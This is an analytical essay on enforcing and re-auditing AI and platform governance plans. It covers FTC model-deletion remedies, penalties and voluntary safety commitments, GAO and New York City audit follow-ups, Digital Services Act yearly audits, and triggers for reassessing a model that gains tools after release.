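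In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built with data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system flagged innocent customers. A 2023 settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and the models built from them, and banned it for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance.

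The FTC has used this remedy in only a handful of cases, and these three involved fairly narrow systems. Deleting a large general-purpose model would do much more harm to other people, including every business that had built a product on it. It would also achieve little if the developer had already let the public download the model, because the copies would remain.

Deleting a model makes most sense when the breach helped create it, as at Everalbum. If a lab trained a model lawfully but skipped a promised safety test, suspending the model until the lab completes the test would fix the problem without destroying the model. Bonds and approval before launch have an advantage over both remedies because they don't depend on the regulator discovering the breach.

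### Whether heavy penalties weaken promises

Companies that write their own plans can respond to a larger fine by promising less. Suppose a lab considers promising that outsiders will test every model for eight weeks, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will miss this target once. If a breach would certainly bring a $1 million fine, the promise has an expected cost of $100,000, which the lab may accept for the sake of its reputation. If the fine is $1.2 billion, the expected cost is $120 million, and the lab's lawyers will probably replace the promise with "appropriate external testing".

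Penalties can also discourage companies from discussing risks at all. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* argued that the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this danger, but cautious lawyers may still advise companies not to discuss it.

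Anthropic's experience shows that fines aren't the only cause of this problem. The company's own policy created the pressure, which GovAI also describes, not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. Low penalties therefore don't guarantee that ambitious promises will last.

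The best reply to the objection is to set minimum content by law, because a company can't avoid a statutory duty by deleting a sentence from its framework. California's law has few such minimums. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose and only required them to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a company could therefore comply by saying that it does almost nothing because it considers the risks unimportant.

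The group wants a federal law that would let agencies set standards, including minimum safety measures drawn from the industry's best practices. It cites New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. After the group wrote, Governor Hochul agreed to amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, so it is now a weaker example.

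Minimum standards have problems of their own. Regulators know less about the models than the labs do, and a specific test may be obsolete within a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that technical rules go out of date and wants to give an agency the power to update them. Companies may also treat the minimum as all they need to do.

A law could deal with that last problem by punishing violations of the minimum requirements more heavily than missed voluntary targets. Skipping a required test or lying about its result would bring a heavy penalty. A company that missed a more ambitious target it had set itself would have to disclose the failure promptly and explain how it would correct it, but would pay a large fine only if it hid the failure. Companies would then have less reason to remove their most ambitious promises, and they couldn't avoid the basic safeguards by promising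 nothing.

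## Returning to check, and reopening old plans

An auditor may need to return to an organisation for a re-audit or a reassessment. A re-audit checks whether the organisation has fixed the faults found in an earlier audit. A reassessment checks whether the plan still fits the system, which may have changed since the last check. Suppose an auditor finds that a hospital isn't deleting old patient records. Returning a year later to look at the deletion logs is a re-audit. If the hospital has meanwhile connected its records to an AI assistant, it also needs a reassessment, because deleting old records on time won't stop the assistant from revealing recent ones.

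### Following recommendations until they close

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) made 1,833 recommendations in fiscal year 2025. It can't force federal agencies to carry them out, so it keeps checking whether they have. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, its staff update the status of each recommendation at least once a year and must verify what the agency reports, for example by reading documents, searching databases, interviewing officials or asking the agency's inspector general. Staff can't count a recommendation as implemented if the agency has only partly acted on it. Once they mark one as implemented, a senior executive and a separate quality office review it.

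A recommendation can also close without anyone acting on it. GAO labels a recommendation "Closed – not implemented" when the agency hasn't done what GAO intended but events have made it pointless. A list of closed recommendations can therefore include faults that were never corrected.

The latest four-year implementation rate, for fiscal year 2024, is 70%, the lowest in five years. The earlier rates were between 75% and 77%. For 2025, GAO switched to a five-year window and reported 77%. Both figures describe the recommendations GAO made in fiscal year 2020, so the increase reflects the extra year agencies had to act on them and isn't evidence of a recovery. GAO explained the change openly. Based on past data, it expected the extra year to add about four percentage points, so the actual increase of seven is mildly good news.

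Some recommendations take much longer. In 2016 GAO advised the Department of Education to set minimum hours for the call centres that help student borrowers, which it did in October 2024. An October 2014 recommendation to include tax breaks in the government's inventory of its programmes took until January 2025. Both would have counted as failures after four or five years, and an auditor who made only one return visit would probably have left them recorded that way. In January 2022 New York City's Audit Bureau dropped what it called a "once and done" approach. It now follows each recommendation until it knows the final outcome, and publishes a tracker.

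These rates don't show how much the tracking itself achieves, because nobody knows how many recommendations agencies would have carried out anyway.

### New York City's AI governance in 2023 and 2026

The New York State Comptroller, whose office reviewed the enforcement of the hiring law, has also audited the city's own use of AI. The first audit, published in 2023, covered the agencies responsible for policing, schools, buildings and children's services from January 2019 to November 2022. City & State's *State comptroller* reports that the police used facial recognition that a federal institute had evaluated, but the auditors saw no evidence that the police had reviewed the evaluation or decided what accuracy they would accept. The auditors also found that the buildings department let approved facade inspectors use AI but kept no record of which tools they used, because it didn't consider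 itself responsible for the tools.

The audit recommended that the city adopt a unified framework for AI, identify the gaps in its policies, and put in place policies that would create an effective governance structure. The Comptroller's office followed up, and on 27 August 2026 it reported that the city had "partially implemented" each recommendation, according to Smart Cities Dive.

The three verdicts are identical and show little about what changed, so the table compares the faults that led to the recommendations with the situation in 2026. The table also draws on City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*.

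| Fault in the 2023 audit | Position in the 2026 follow-up |
|---|---|
| No rules or guidance on how agencies should use AI | Definitions of AI, a steering committee and preliminary guidance on generative AI, but no requirements for approving tools and no definition of acceptable use |
| No formal policy at any of the four agencies for tracking what their tools were for or what resulted | A risk-assessment process, still in development and partly voluntary; no finished procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias |
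| An incomplete public list: agencies reported 23 tools in 2020 and the city published 16 | A record number of tools listed in March 2026, according to the city, but still no complete inventory |
| No way for the public to complain about a tool | Still no formal process |

Under GAO's rule, the city's implementation rate would be zero out of three, though a city official could truthfully say that the city had acted on every recommendation. The city also tracks its progress on the 37 actions in the AI Action Plan it published in October 2023, and reports the results in the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025). The city chose those actions itself, so it could complete most of them without fixing the faults the auditors found.

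The recommendations are partly to blame. It is hard to tell when a city has finished creating an "effective" governance structure, but anyone could check whether it had published all 23 tools that agencies reported. A law may now achieve more than the recommendations did. The City Council has required the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to evaluate agencies' tools and create a process for complaints. By that date City Hall had budgeted for six posts, but it announced nothing further about the office's work over the summer.

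The case also shows why a re-audit can't replace a reassessment. The first audit period ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even if the city had fixed every fault on the 2023 list, it would still have needed to work out what to do about chatbots.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts both kinds of check on a fixed schedule. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook and Google Search. Each year these services go through four steps:

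1. The company assesses the "systemic" risks of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.
2. It adopts measures to reduce those risks.
3. An independent auditor, which the company hires, checks whether it is meeting its duties under the DSA.
4. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company has one month to write a report on how it will carry out the recommendations. It must give reasons for any it rejects.

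The third and fourth steps come from Article 37, which *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) summarises as a duty to be audited and then act on the result. The next year's auditor can see whether the company did so.

#### Whether the faults disappeared

Companies published the first audits in late 2024 and the second in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 19 services in the first round with 23 in the second. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it has an interest in the system's reputation. The share of opinions on individual duties that were negative fell from 11% to 6%, which KPMG calls a steady improvement. The share of services with a negative overall opinion hardly changed, going from 84% to 83%. A single failed duty is usually enough to make the overall opinion negative.

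Some faults became much rarer, while others spread.

| Duty | Negative opinions, 2024 | Negative opinions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Give users reasons for restricting their content | 26% | 5% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Process reports of illegal content properly | 36% | 14% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to their report and how to challenge the decision | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to reports from officially recognised "trusted flaggers" | 0% | 23% |

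The worst result in the table, 43%, means that 9 of 21 platforms failed to notify people properly. New services alone can't explain this. Four of the 23 services were new, so at least five older platforms failed, compared with about three the year before.

Individual services also got worse. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round. In the second, it had the highest share of negative opinions of any service.

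The fall from 11% to 6% may also overstate how much companies fixed, because KPMG's percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion. Suppose an auditor examines 100 duties and gives 11 negative opinions. The next year it repeats five of those opinions and gives no opinion on the other six duties. The negative share falls to 5 out of 94, or about 5%, even if the platform has fixed nothing.

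#### How X lost its negative findings

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI Consulting, the first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but didn't give it to FTI.

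X refused to carry out the recommendations, arguing that the European Commission was already investigating the same duties and might disagree with FTI. It then hired a new auditor, BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation, so the negative findings disappeared without X having to correct anything.

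The industry group's advice has some basis, since the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. But an auditor could judge the evidence it has and say that it may not have seen everything. Some audit rules require companies to change auditors, so a change isn't suspicious in itself. The problem is that X could choose the replacement, whereas Gujarat's reform of auditors' pay and selection stopped companies there from choosing their own auditors. Requiring each new auditor to report on every finding the last one left open would help, even if companies still chose their auditors.

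*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) covers the third round of reports, which companies were still publishing in early December. Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor, and FTI rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The re-audit showed that the fault remained but couldn't make Pornhub correct it. The company still refuses to verify ages across the whole site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites.

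#### What a clean audit is worth

By KPMG's count, Snapchat and the pornography site Stripchat were the only services with no negative opinions in the second round. Soon afterwards, the Commission issued preliminary findings that Stripchat and three other pornography sites had broken the DSA, partly because they let visitors simply declare that they were adults (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, published by a campaign group). The Commission also opened an investigation into whether Snapchat protects children from grooming and criminal recruitment.

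Neither case has ended in a finding against the company, and the Commission was applying guidelines on minors that it published only in July 2025. But the auditors may also have applied a less demanding test. Albert reports that in the first round they mostly checked whether companies had documented their procedures and linked each risk to a measure. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) similarly criticises auditors' reluctance to interpret the law or assess systemic risks in any depth. A company can pass that kind of audit with a well-organised plan even if its measures are ineffective.

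#### What the Commission enforced

By January 2026, the Commission had sent companies 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. Only one had led to a fine, the €120 million imposed on X in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. The Commission still hadn't decided whether X was managing its systemic risks properly.

Later fines were larger and more closely related to mitigation plans. In 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million because its risk assessment relied on general information about e-commerce instead of examining Temu's own service. Data protection regulators have punished poor assessments in much the same way. Temu hadn't published an audit report by December 2025, so the public audits can't have contributed much to the case. Separately, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital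 Services Act* announced a preliminary finding that Temu's measures against illegal products were also inadequate. AliExpress, another marketplace, has been fined €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

These cases suggest that the Commission's own investigations have put more pressure on platforms than the yearly audits. The audits might still help the Commission decide what to investigate, but it hasn't explained how much it uses them.

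### When more inspections change little

The DSA's auditors return every year, but a second experiment in Gujarat gives a reason for caution about recommending the same for other auditors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. The factories with more inspections complied only slightly better than the others.

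The researchers' explanation is that the extra visits went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose where to go, it concentrated on the factories it expected to be the dirtiest. Those might get ten visits a year, while half of all factories got fewer than one. On the random visits, inspectors found fewer of the extreme polluters that the regulator was willing to punish. The researchers estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one, but this estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the main result.

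There is still a case for random checks on New York's employers, which would measure how common evasion is. An agency that wants to reduce violations should send most of its inspectors where it expects serious ones and check a smaller random sample to test its expectations. This is harder with AI developers. Gujarat's inspectors knew a good deal about which factories were dirty, although the researchers thought their information was poor. No regulator yet has comparable knowledge of AI companies' internal systems.

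Return visits also need consequences. When the Danish data protection regulator went back to the municipalities using Google's school software, it checked whether they had followed its earlier orders. An auditor who returns to X each year has much less influence, because X can decline the auditor's recommendations.

### What reopens an old plan

A re-audit needs only a date and a list of faults, but a reassessment is harder to schedule because somebody has to notice that the system or its surroundings have changed. The rules differ on which changes require a reassessment and on who decides whether such a change has occurred.

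| Rule | Trigger for a new assessment or review | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Supplemental environmental impact statement (US) | A substantial change to the project, or significant new information, while federal action remains | The federal agency |
| GDPR, Article 35(11) | A change in the risk, or any other time a review is necessary | The controller |
| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | A scheduled date, or a change in the system's functions or scope | The department |
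| Digital Services Act | Every year, and before launching a function likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks | The platform |
| OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework | A new frontier model, or a change in how an existing model is deployed that makes the old reports inapplicable | OpenAI |
| Google's framework | An update with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Google |
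| Anthropic's 2024 rule on evaluations | A set interval, which it lengthened from three months to six | The calendar, until Anthropic changes the interval |

Environmental law has the longest experience with this problem. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that an agency must supplement its environmental study if important new information emerges while it still has major action to take. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), it held that the study for an approved land-use plan didn't need a supplement, because approving the plan had completed the action. New evidence of harm may therefore arrive too late to require the agency to reopen its study, even if the harm continues.

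The GDPR's rule has no such cut-off, but it is somewhat circular, because a controller may need a review to find out that the risk has changed. A controller could also pass the review by following an outdated assessment exactly.

A vague trigger causes trouble even when companies are audited. The DSA doesn't define the "critical impact" that calls for an extra assessment. Albert found at least three first-round audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, that advised the company to write a clearer policy on when to do one. None of the three auditors named a feature that should already have been assessed. The rule can still matter. TikTok launched a scheme that rewarded people for using its app, without assessing the risks first, and then withdrew it from the EU.

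### A model that gains tools after release

Suppose a company releases a model in January that can only answer questions. In June it lets the same model browse the web, run programs, send emails and work for hours without asking permission. The company hasn't retrained the model, so a file comparison would show no difference. But the model could now carry out a fraud it could previously only describe, and the January safeguards may only check what it writes to the user.

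A trigger based on the release of a new model would miss this change. A trigger based on a jump in capability might catch it, but only if the company repeats its tests with the tools switched on. If it tests the model alone, it will get January's scores again and may conclude that nothing has changed. Reassessing every six months would catch the change, but if the launch could fall at any point between two assessments, the model would operate with its new capabilities for three months on average before being reassessed, and for almost six at worst.

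OpenAI's second trigger fits the case better because it covers significant new features on an existing model. OpenAI would still have to decide that the features made its earlier reports inapplicable, and the product team waiting to launch those features would prefer that the reports still applied.

Canada's rule is the clearest in this case. A department using the model must update its assessment because the system's functions have changed, whatever its test scores. But the department can only do this if it knows about the change. If the supplier switches on the new tools in a routine software update, an official who completed the questionnaire in January may not realise that her answers are out of date. A hospital with a data protection impact assessment would have the same problem. Contracts could solve much of this problem by requiring suppliers to announce new functions in advance and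 leave them off until the customer agrees.

The DSA has the best timing because it requires the assessment before launch. It will soon apply to ChatGPT, the best-known AI product. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million users in the EU, and the company has until the end of December to comply (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). OpenAI could argue that an agent that sends emails isn't part of a search engine, or that the agent's impact isn't critical. The first audit may show whether an auditor is willing to disagree.

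A more dependable trigger would be a change to a published list of the model's permissions, such as internet access, the ability to run code or spend money, and the longest time it may work without human approval. Adding a permission or extending the time limit would require a reassessment before launch. Outsiders could often tell whether the company had complied, because new features of a public product are easier to see than test results. To limit the work, the reassessment could cover only the risks that the change affects, with a full review at a set interval to catch gradual changes.

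Even that list would miss some cases. Many businesses use a model through a programming interface and connect their own tools to it. A small company could give January's model control of its email and bank account. The developer would have added no new feature to assess, so the duty would have to fall on the company, which may never have read the original plan.
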